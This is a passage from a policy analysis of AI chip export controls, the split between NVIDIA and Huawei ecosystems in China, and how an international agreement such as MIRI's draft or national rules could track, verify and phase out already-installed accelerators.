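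The 600,000 chips would add about a third to the computing power inside China, and they equal about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026. If Huawei's new chips were the only addition this year, the share of NVIDIA and AMD chips in China's computing power would fall from about half to about a third. Adding the Hong Kong stock as well would make it 46 per cent. Beijing's decision about this one stockpile therefore has a large effect on the share, although smuggling and sales by other Chinese companies would change these figures.

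Chinese companies still want NVIDIA's hardware. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US controls, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Some of the cards may never arrive, but the total is nearly three times the AI chip revenue Huawei expects in 2026. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Companies firmly committed to Huawei's platform would have little reason to place such orders or pay such prices.

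### Five countries without a domestic supplier

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for the licence requirement in its November rule because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). None of these countries has a chip business comparable to Huawei's. If the United States dropped the requirement, their operators could order NVIDIA chips again and run the same software as before, so the division should end soon afterwards.

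They would find it hard to build an alternative in the meantime. Xu says Huawei can't make enough chips for China and has no plans to expand abroad, although it supplies a few foreign customers. Designing a chip at home and having it made abroad is also difficult. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that the November rule requires a licence before a factory can hand over certain advanced chips, unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. A company can be authorized only if it is based in Taiwan or in one of the mostly allied countries on a list. The firm gives Israel as an example of a country left out, and a start-up in Malaysia or Brazil would probably have the same problem.

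The rule could have a more lasting effect on who owns the data centres. It exempts US-headquartered buyers, so a Malaysian operator can sell its H100s to an American cloud company more easily than to a local one. The five largest US owners had already raised their share of the world's computing power from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Customers who move to one of those companies build their systems around its storage and security tools, which makes leaving expensive. A short-lived licence requirement could therefore leave the region with more American owners, even if the chips stay the same.

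Monitoring may also spread. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. The US Commerce Department says it may respond with import restrictions if countries tolerate evasion, and the rule includes a way to add more countries to the list, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These measures would reduce the number of unmonitored operators but might also drive some customers away.

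Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that unless people also have affordable, monitored alternatives, restrictions push demand towards smugglers, offshore providers and unmonitored computers. He cites smuggling cases and the growth of tools for running AI models locally. This evidence shows that people have ways around restrictions, but not how much demand has moved because of them, since many people run models locally for privacy or to save money. His proposal to subsidise monitored cloud access is still sensible, because it would give honest users a reason to stay where auditors can see them.

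### Universities and small firms

For a university in an unrestricted country, the most important division is usually between old and new chips, and it can last much longer there than in the world as a whole. A laboratory that replaces a fifth of its original machines each year still has 40 per cent of them after three years. By then, at current growth rates, exempt chips would supply only about 6 per cent of the world's computing power. The laboratory's budget causes this difference, and a compute rule would widen it only if it made new chips more expensive or old ones harder to trade.

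Old chips also lose software support. CUDA 13, which NVIDIA released in August 2025, dropped the generation that includes the V100, a chip from 2017. If NVIDIA supports the A100 for about eight years too, new versions of CUDA will drop it around 2028. Owners could keep using older versions, but some new models and tools wouldn't run on them. NVIDIA makes these decisions for its own commercial and technical reasons, so they would divide users even without compute rules.

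Cheaper inference helps owners of older hardware. According to Stanford's AI Index, which Gomes cites, the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level system fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A small company can do useful work with a modest model on a few A100s. But Gomes adds that cheap inference doesn't enable anyone to train a model, and training capacity is still concentrated in a few places. According to research he cites, only 30 countries had public cloud sites offering GPUs.

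There is little evidence about how Chinese universities and small firms are coping. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) mentions one university procurement in October, for two H200s at 437,350 yuan each (about $65,000). This shows that a university could obtain at least a couple of good chips, but most departments could not afford a large cluster at that price.

### Did export controls create a rival?

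NVIDIA says the controls divided the AI ecosystem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said they made a US company cede a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. In April he said on a podcast that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that selling weaker NVIDIA chips in China would deny Huawei a protected market from which it could expand abroad. NVIDIA has a financial interest in this argument, but the mechanism is plausible, because each sale Huawei gains brings in money to develop better chips and adds a customer who can find bugs.

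The order of events supports part of this argument. According to ServerNews, US restrictions on the H20 in 2025 alarmed Beijing, and officials began urging companies to switch to domestic accelerators. Xu says Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but their supply is guaranteed. A buyer who has lost access to the A100, the H800 and then the H20 has good reason to value that guarantee. Choosing a slower chip for this reason is a reasonable response to an unreliable supplier, not the kind of accidental mistake that Liebowitz and Margolis doubted.

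China's AI ambitions are older than the controls. King's College London notes that in 2017 Beijing adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that a new state fund worth about $138 billion invests in areas including semiconductors. Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in August 2019, more than three years before the broad controls on AI chips. The launch is imperfect evidence, however, because the United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist three months earlier. China also has good reason to want its own chip factories regardless of US policy, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

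McGuire (2025) argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the size of the gap matters more than whether China has its own industry. He writes that the purpose of the controls is to maximise America's AI advantage by keeping China short of computing power. On his figures, the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Even in his most optimistic scenario for Huawei, the company's 2026 output is about 4 per cent of NVIDIA's, close to Epoch AI's later estimate.

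McGuire and NVIDIA can both be partly right, because the United States restricts chipmaking machines and memory as well as finished chips. Keeping finished chips out of China gives Huawei more customers, while the other restrictions limit how many chips it can make for them. As long as Huawei sells everything it makes, blocking the H200 can't raise its sales much, and allowing the H200 wouldn't necessarily reduce them. That weakens the argument for selling H200s to hold Huawei back. NVIDIA's argument about software is stronger, because programmers could spend years improving CANN before Huawei has enough chips to meet demand.

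McGuire also thought China's refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, a view that events in 2026 have tested. After the United States offered a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power, Beijing still left 600,000 of the new chips in Hong Kong. It may be holding out for Blackwell chips, but the simpler explanation is that it wants to protect domestic suppliers and will accept a shortage to do so. That favours the view that China would have built its own industry anyway, though NVIDIA could reply that four years of restrictions persuaded Beijing to accept the shortage.

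China would probably have built AI chips without the controls, but its private companies would have adopted them much more slowly. A better test would require both governments to allow large sales of NVIDIA chips to China for a year or two. If Chinese developers then moved back to NVIDIA for both training and inference, the present split would be mostly a result of scarcity and government orders. If they kept training on Huawei chips even though faster ones were affordable, that would be strong evidence of lock-in, but it wouldn't show who caused it. To find that out, researchers would need to compare how quickly companies adopted Chinese chips before and after each US restriction, and separate the companies' own choices from official pressure.

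Such a test won't happen soon if Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act. According to Eastland, the act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A ban that took effect in December 2026 would last until at least June 2028. Huawei plans to release two new accelerators in 2027, so Chinese developers would have to decide whether to write software for those chips before they could legally buy a Blackwell.

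McGuire's position is easier to test because it depends on Huawei's output after its stock of foreign parts runs out. If that output falls towards 1 per cent of NVIDIA's by 2028, the controls will be limiting China as he intends. If it rises well above 4 per cent, or Huawei begins exporting in large numbers, NVIDIA's warning about a global rival will be more convincing.

### How much is due to chips already in China?

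The NVIDIA chips that China already owns have slowed its move away from CUDA. China legally bought about 1.9 million NVIDIA data-centre chips, and more than three-quarters were H20s, whose fast memory makes them good at inference. Their owners have good reason to keep engineers who know CUDA. If China had started with no NVIDIA chips, the same export ban would have pushed developers to Huawei sooner, and the shortage of computing power would have been worse.

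The repair trade in A100s and H100s also depends on chips already in the country. High prices for new NVIDIA servers, Huawei's extra customers and Beijing's distrust of American suppliers come mainly from export denial, and would exist even without the old chips. The software split has both causes, because export denial gives developers a reason to leave CUDA while the chips they already own give them a reason to stay.

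The reason to stay with NVIDIA's software will weaken as the old chips wear out. If the chips last six years, the last A800s and H800s bought legally would retire in about 2029 and the last H20s in 2031, although repairs could keep some running longer. If the owners can replace them with newer NVIDIA chips, they can keep their software. If they can't, the division between software platforms will become harder to reverse as the division between old and new chips disappears.

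## What would an international agreement do with existing chips?

So far, the United States and China have mostly used chip rules against each other. Some researchers have proposed agreements under which both countries would limit AI training and check each other's data centres. National rules can leave most installed chips unregulated, but such an agreement would have to cover them because there are already enough to train models beyond its limits.

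The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. MIRI's researchers fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work, would cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

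### Why not exempt the installed base?

Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in just under twelve days. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, those chips would be 0.002 per cent of the total. Scher and colleagues therefore worry about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share.

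Better algorithms would also let the same chips train more capable models. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability level falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, 1,000 H100s could do in 12 days the training that would take them 105 days now. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

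A voluntary register would not account for every existing chip because some owners would refuse to join. The United States and China would also each suspect the other of holding chips back. Remote checks can't replace a search, because they require a firmware update that owners of undiscovered chips can decline.

### What the draft would require

A council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body would coordinate inspections and keep the records.

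| What the draft limits | Threshold | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New training run | 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Group of chips | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 gigabytes of memory | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have links between servers totalling more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. The last test covers distant sites that train one model over slow connections.

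For old chips, the memory limit is stricter than the limit on computing power. If only computing power counted, an owner could keep 50 A100s outside the system. But the larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, the same as an H100, so 17 of them would exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit. A single eight-chip B200 server exceeds the computing power limit, with a TPP of 288,000 against the permitted 253,184.

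Countries would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the threshold, register it and bring it into a monitored site. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where available, and countries would update it at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. This would outlaw most of the repair trade that now keeps A100s and H100s running in China.

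An agreement could gather the chips without confiscating them. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, under private ownership, once inspectors had added cameras and seals. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a larger site but could keep using them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could also offer cheap electricity or buy the chips.

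At the monitored sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work. If they couldn't verify this, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This last resort would work equally well on an A100 and a B300, but the owner would lose the use of the chips.

### How would officials find the chips?

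Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could finish a banned run soonest.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for monitoring all clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline is close to the time a cluster of that size would need for a banned run, but a cluster just below a cut-off would have much longer than it needs. One with 9,000 H100s could finish in 31 hours, while officials would have until day 10 to find it.

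This timetable also conflicts with the draft's main text, which allows only 120 days for every group above 16. The longer schedule seems more realistic. According to the draft, clusters of 10,000 are probably easy to find, clusters of 1,000 might be, and clusters below 100 are likely to be quite difficult to find.

Satellite images and electricity data are most useful for detecting the largest sites. Each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so a site with 10,000 of them draws 14 megawatts, and its substation and waste heat are hard to hide. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose large power supplies could conceal a data centre. Electricity data would reveal little about a group of 16 H100s, which draws about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three electric cars on home chargers.

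For smaller clusters, officials would depend more on reporting and investigation. Every owner above the threshold would be legally required to report, and investigators could compare the reports with sales records. They could also interview technicians, pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, and watch repair shops and smuggling networks. Firmware that reports a chip's location might catch some private owners, especially if it came with essential security fixes, but the draft doesn't rely on it to catch a government.

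Many of these methods work only if the government wants to find the chips. If a state were hiding its own chips, foreign inspectors would have to rely more on satellites, intelligence and whistleblowers. The draft therefore advises governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before any agreement takes effect.

### Which checks are ready?

Inspectors could start with little new technology if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin site visits, chip counts and camera monitoring immediately, but that remote location checks would need new chips or an added processor. Engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor described earlier in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods in the survey need years of research.

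Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to detect and several small ones can train a model together. Tracking is simplest for future chips, which inspectors could follow from the factory. For chips already in service, inspectors would have to start with owners' declarations and site visits.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The layers would apply to installed chips in different ways.

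| Layer | What it would mean for installed chips |
|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Owners might have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Technicians could add them, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors | Technicians could add them, but they might miss small violations |
| Whistleblower programmes | No change to the chips |
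| Interviews with staff | No change to the chips |
| National intelligence | No change to the chips |

Replacing chips would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and NVIDIA had sold more than 8 million accelerators of all types by October 2025. Taps and sensors would cost less per chip, but precise monitoring might require millions of them. One sensor per rack would be more practical if the parties could accept larger errors.

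A country could cheat by keeping chips at undeclared sites, where even perfect sensors at declared sites wouldn't detect them. To find these chips, Baker and colleagues suggest a chain of custody, in which inspectors trace random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They concede that existing chips "would be a challenge" because nobody has tracked them from the start, though inspectors could perhaps still establish where many of them are and who owns them.

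Whistleblowers could help reveal chips missing from the records. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, excluding staff at Microsoft. If 300 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. With only 30 people, it would be 26 per cent. A government could choose a small, loyal team, which would be easier to assemble if AI systems did more of the engineering.

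### How many chips could the accounts miss?

Inspectors could test the declarations by comparing them with production:

unexplained chips = produced − retired − declared − lawfully undeclared

The last term is necessary because the MIRI draft lets people keep small groups of chips without declaring them. The following example uses the 50 million H100-equivalents extrapolated earlier for the end of 2026 as the production figure. The other estimates are invented.

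| Item | Estimate (million H100-equivalents) | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 50.0 | ± 2.5 |
| Retired or destroyed | 1.0 | ± 0.5 |
| Declared | 47.0 | ± 0.5 |
| Lawfully undeclared | 0.5 | ± 0.25 |
| Unexplained | 1.5 | ± 2.6 |

An error of 5 per cent in production is plausible for public estimates. Epoch AI's mistake over Oracle's chips was about that large. If the four errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

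√(2.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.25²) ≈ 2.6 million

The accounts are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about 4.1 million hidden chips. The error alone is equivalent to more than 160,000 groups of 16 H100s.

Factory records would greatly reduce the error in the count. If manufacturers' serial numbers cut the production error to 0.5 per cent, the combined error would fall to about 790,000 H100-equivalents, or 49,000 groups of 16. Most of the remaining error would come from uncertainty about retired chips and declarations, so there is good reason to certify the destruction of broken chips. But even if the combined error were only 0.1 per cent of production, 50,000 H100-equivalents could be missing, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in under six hours if they were all in one data centre. To rule out a single hidden group of 17 H100s, the accounts would have to be accurate to about one part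 in 3 million.

World totals are also a poor guide to what one country holds. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, while Epoch AI's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If China declared 300,000 smuggled chips, that figure would fit both ranges, but US officials could not tell whether it was the full number or less than a fifth of it.

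Officials could still use chip accounts to decide where to look. A reseller with 5,000 chips missing from its records would be worth investigating even if the world total never balanced. The accounts would suit Baker and colleagues' six-layer scheme better than the MIRI draft, because the scheme is meant to detect uses that involve thousands of chips for several months. Under the MIRI draft, officials would have to rely mainly on informants, police work and the slowness of small clusters for groups near the limit of 16.

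### How do the proposals answer objections?

The objection about small clusters is hard to answer with accounting alone. Scher and colleagues reply that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level, and that few individuals own that many, since 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would lower the limit to eight if necessary. But this reply depends on the ban on algorithm research. If training became three times as efficient each year, keeping the same protection would mean lowering the limit from 16 to about five after one year and below two after two. Owners could also pool many small groups of chips through low-communication training, which the draft would forbid but inspectors might struggle to detect.

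Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its training code and data, and inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run. Companies would object to this intrusion. To reduce what they must reveal, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting country supply and secure a small computer cluster, while the inspected country controls everything that leaves the building. Inspectors could rerun declared work there and take away little more than a pass or fail result. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the unfinished research and infrastructure tasks.

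Monitoring might also help an authoritarian government, because it would centralise chips and track researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that superintelligence could otherwise put unrivalled power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. Only people who think companies might soon build superintelligence will find that argument persuasive. The safeguards Scher and colleagues suggest, such as narrow legal powers and shared international control, would be useful in any case. Baker and colleagues would limit the danger by monitoring only large-scale computing.

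Military and intelligence sites may have more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI. The draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors there, though according to the draft, other countries might consider this unfair. A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, which the host would have to allow within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could apparently each block an inspection of their own territory. The draft limits these inspections to 20 per country per year, far too few to check thousands of small sites. Both countries would therefore keep relying on their own intelligence agencies.

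States that refuse to join are the hardest problem, because a ban on selling them new chips does not affect the ones they already have. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement led by the United States and China would attract nearly everyone else, since members could keep and buy AI chips under supervision while outsiders could not buy any. Their draft agreement would use sanctions against states that stayed out and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on their hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its chips. They acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

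The draft agreement would keep existing AI chips so that people can go on using current AI services, and would rely on inspectors and the threat of force to prevent misuse. If a government expelled the inspectors, other countries would have very little time to respond, because a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the banned level in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give other countries more time, because a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

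## Which policy designs fit hardware that is already in use?

A government that only wants installed accelerators to follow its rules has choices ranging from leaving the chips alone to buying them. The table compares eight of these choices, all milder than destroying the world's AI chips, which would be an emergency measure.

| Design | Old computing power it reaches | Cost to lawful owners | Effect on replacement | Can officials check compliance? |
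|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption (grandfathering) | None | None | Slows it | Yes, if they can prove a chip's age |
| Exemption with an end date | All of it, but late | Early replacement | Speeds it near the date | Yes, for chips on record |
| Registration with amnesty | Whatever owners declare | Paperwork | Little | Well for large owners, badly for hidden ones |
| Retrofit where software suffices | H100s and newer | Low | Little | Yes, for enrolled chips |
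| Site checks | Any chip at a known site | A fixed cost per visit | Little | Yes, on the day of the visit |
| Buy-back or trade-in | Whatever owners will sell | None; taxpayers pay | Speeds it | Yes, if officials destroy the chips |
| Limit on use | All of it, for restricted work | Lost customers; record-keeping | Little | Hard at private clusters |
| Cap on a country's total | Old chips only if the cap counts them | Falls on late applicants | Can slow it | Badly, without ownership records |

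The policy designs that burden owners least generally cover the fewest chips. The main exception is a limit on what chips can be used for, which covers every chip but doesn't affect most owners because they never do the restricted work.

### Exemptions and their end dates

Under full grandfathering, officials would still need to check whether a chip predates the rule, because an H100 made the month before looks the same as one made the month after. People would then have a reason to steal serial-number labels from older hardware, like the labels that workers allegedly moved to dummy servers in the Supermicro case. Officials would do better to rely on an H100's cryptographically signed identity than on its label.

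Lawmakers also have to decide whether the exemption belongs to the chip or to its owner. If it belongs to the chip, it survives a sale, and buyers who want to avoid the rule will pay extra for it. In 1986 the US Congress stopped civilians from buying new machine guns but let them keep and resell registered ones, which now sell for tens of thousands of dollars. If the exemption belongs to the owner, it ends when the chip changes hands, much as it would for an H100 in Frankfurt under the Chip Security Act. Evaders then can't buy exempt chips, but the lower resale price gives owners another reason not to replace theirs, which adds to the vintage effect.

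An exemption with an end date gives owners a deadline for replacing their chips. By the earlier replacement figures, work on new chips becomes cheaper than running an old A100 after about two and a half years, and cheaper than running an old H100 after nearly five. A five-year exemption would therefore cost most owners little, while a two-year one would force them to scrap H100s with almost three years of profitable work left. But the longer exemption carries more risk, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete twenty training runs of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in five years.

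Owners also have to believe that the compliance date will hold. The AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide export limits that the Biden administration published in January 2025, required compliance from 15 May of that year. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). A company that had rearranged its data centres early would have wasted its money, and its managers might well wait longer next time.

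### What did earlier phase-outs do about old equipment?

Gomes argues that chip rules need only govern "the margin of new compute" and cites the Montreal Protocol and the end of leaded petrol as precedents. Both succeeded, but they treated old equipment differently.

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. The treaty limits production and trade. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs for most uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Owners could keep their old refrigerators and refill them with recycled or stockpiled gas. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about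 2066 over Antarctica.

The exempt equipment still did some harm. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2020 that the CFCs left in old equipment and foam could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years if they all escaped. The European Union set end dates that the treaty did not require. Owners had to remove most fire-fighting systems that used halons, a related group of gases, by the end of 2003, with exceptions for critical uses such as aircraft. For HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many cooling systems, the EU banned refills with new gas from 2010 and with recycled gas from 2015, so owners could keep their machines only until they leaked.

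Leaded petrol is a weaker precedent for exempting old hardware, because the United States could change the fuel that old cars burned without waiting for the cars to be scrapped. American filling stations began selling unleaded petrol widely in 1974, for new cars with catalytic converters that lead would ruin. Older cars kept burning leaded petrol for another decade. The Environmental Protection Agency then cut the permitted lead from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986, whatever the age of the car, and a full ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. Average blood lead in the US population fell by 78 per cent between surveys in 1976–80 and 1988–91, largely because there was less lead in petrol.

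Policies that work by changing a machine's fuel don't suit old accelerators, which run on electricity. A regulator can't make electricity unsuitable for one kind of chip. The closest equivalents to fuel are firmware updates, spare parts and repairs, but independent workshops in Shenzhen already repair accelerators without NVIDIA's help.

The harms from ozone-depleting gases and AI chips also differ. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas released, so a country that eliminated 98 per cent of its emissions had solved most of its share of the problem. But the remaining 2 per cent of H100s could be enough for a very large secret training run. An old chip also becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve, unlike an old refrigerator.

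Cheating on compute rules is also harder to detect than emitting a banned gas, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere and a hidden training run leaves no such trace. In 2018, American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012. Later measurements traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again by 2019.

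People keep refrigerators and cars for well over a decade, but chips become inadequate for newer AI models within a few years. This helps Gomes's argument where a rule only has to cover most AI work.

### Amnesties and buy-backs

Some owners of unregistered chips have broken the law, and others bought chips without knowing their history. According to Mondaq, a US export rule called General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, store, use, lend or dispose of an item they know was exported illegally. Even a buyer who didn't know an H100 was smuggled can't lawfully run or scrap it without permission after finding out. An amnesty would therefore have to forgive the original violation and authorise a next step, such as running the chip at a monitored site.

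The closest thing in current practice is the voluntary self-disclosure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects from companies that exported chips for restricted remote users. Disclosure usually reduces a penalty but doesn't remove it. For an owner who cares only about money, disclosure pays if

reduced fine < probability of detection × full fine

Suppose the full fine is $50 million and officials detect a quarter of violations, the rate used earlier for smuggling. Staying silent has an expected cost of $12.5 million, so halving the fine to $25 million for disclosure wouldn't persuade this owner. The discount would have to exceed 75 per cent. Legal fees, the threat of prison and the prospect of losing future supply would make disclosure more attractive.

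A generous amnesty could also encourage smuggling if people expected another one to follow. To reduce this risk, a government could limit the amnesty to chips that reached their owners before it was announced. The owners who registered would still mostly be those with something to lose, because a shell company that has already sold its chips gains nothing by registering them.

A buy-back pays owners to give up their chips, and a trade-in gives them a discount on new ones instead. Under the replacement figures used earlier, keeping an H100 saves its owner $2,610 in the first year compared with doing the same work on a new B200. The annual saving shrinks as new chips improve and disappears in the fifth year. The savings total about $6,300, which is the least a rational owner would accept for the chip. The minimum for an A100 is about $960, or $3,000 per H100-equivalent, so a government with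 a fixed budget would remove more computing power by starting with A100s.

Those prices are realistic only if anyone can buy new chips at the normal price. In a shortage, an H100 that rents for $2 an hour brings in about $17,500 a year before costs, and its owner would want far more than $6,300. The buy-back would also compete with buyers in China, who pay several times the US price for restricted servers. It would probably collect chips from owners who were unlikely to break the rules anyway.

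The US "cash for clunkers" trade-in programme of 2009 spent nearly $3 billion to replace about 680,000 old cars with more efficient ones, and dealers destroyed the old engines. To avoid paying for wrecks, the programme accepted only drivable cars that had been registered and insured for a year. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi found that it led to about 370,000 extra purchases in two months, but that sales then fell by nearly as much over the next seven months. Most of the extra buyers would soon have bought a car anyway. Many H100 owners who are short of electricity would likewise soon replace their chips without a trade-in, because they already have good reason to.

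### Different checks for different chips

Requiring retrofits costs little where software is enough, but it would leave out the A100, which can't sign a timed reply. Site checks can cover the chips it leaves out. The Chip Security Act would allow this combination because its requirements can vary by region and by party. For example, the commerce secretary could accept yearly audits for A100s in Frankfurt and require timed replies from H100s in Johor. Huizenga's text doesn't mention variation by chip generation, but it limits requirements to feasible techniques, which should have the same effect.

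Owners could benefit from complying. The secretary's first report to Congress must include any recommendations for more flexible export rules for chips that carry a mechanism. If an H100 with location software were easier to sell in Malaysia than one without it, owners would have a reason to install the software before it was required. The text also allows "reasonable time" to repair a failed mechanism before someone has to report the failure, so a software fault need not immediately put a lawful chip under suspicion.

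The secretary could grant the foreign-competition waiver only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the requirement. Huawei's small output and lack of export plans would make that finding hard to justify today. If Huawei did become a large exporter and the secretary granted a waiver, chips sold abroad while it applied would not need a mechanism until their next transfer, even after the waiver ended. A one-year waiver would therefore add a year's exports to the exempt stock.

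A draft export rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 would have set stricter checks for larger orders. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes quick approval for up to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300s, which is about 3,400 H100-equivalents by total processing performance (TPP). Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to accept on-site inspections by US officials. An organisation installing 200,000 or more in one country would have had to obtain security assurances between governments and invest in US data centres. Inspectors could use the same tiers for installed chips, since a visit to a large site covers far more computing power for the same effort. But the tiers would give owners a reason to spread their chips across smaller sites, so officials would have to count by owner as well as by site.

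Limits on use depend less on what the chip itself can do, and they preserve most of its value. The hard case is an operator whose business depends on the restricted work. A Malaysian data centre built for Chinese tenants may have no other customers ready, so a limit on use could cost its owner as much as a ban on the hardware. Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers do part of the checking. According to National Law Review, if a data centre can't or won't say who owns its customers, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. This puts pressure on an operator that wants more chips, but officials learn nothing from it about a private cluster that has stopped growing.

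### Why a cap on a whole country is hard to run

The AI Diffusion Rule (BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*) is the best-developed example of a national cap. It controlled advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy almost nothing. Each country in between received a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s, 158,000 A100s or 14,600 B300s. Governments that made satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice as much.

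At current growth rates, a country would soon use up such an allocation. If the cap counts installed chips, a country with 20,000 H100-equivalents whose stock grows 2.5-fold a year will reach 50,000 in one year, and doubling the allocation would delay the limit by only about nine months.

How a cap counts old chips also changes owners' incentives. If it counts everything ever imported, a broken chip uses up quota forever, so owners will repair it instead of replacing it. If it counts only working chips, scrapping an old one makes room for a new one, but officials have to confirm that the owner scrapped it. Even a country over its limit would keep the chips it had, because refusing a licence only stops the next delivery. In its comment on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the controls extended to mature chips and servers already deployed around the world (SIA,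 2025). For those products, the burden would have come when an owner tried to move or resell them.

Under an exception for small orders, each recipient could import about 1,700 H100s a year that didn't count towards the national cap. Thirty recipients could import about 51,000 in a year, more than the cap. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out that BIS seemed to rely on recipients to report how much they had already bought. A company that had used up its allowance could ask another to order for it, and the exporter would probably not notice.

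The national quotas would have been hard to manage even with honest buyers. Companies couldn't plan a purchase without knowing how much quota would be left, so CSIS expected them to apply early, before they had firm orders, which would have made the bureau's records less accurate. It was also unclear how officials should choose among applicants competing for the last of a country's allocation.

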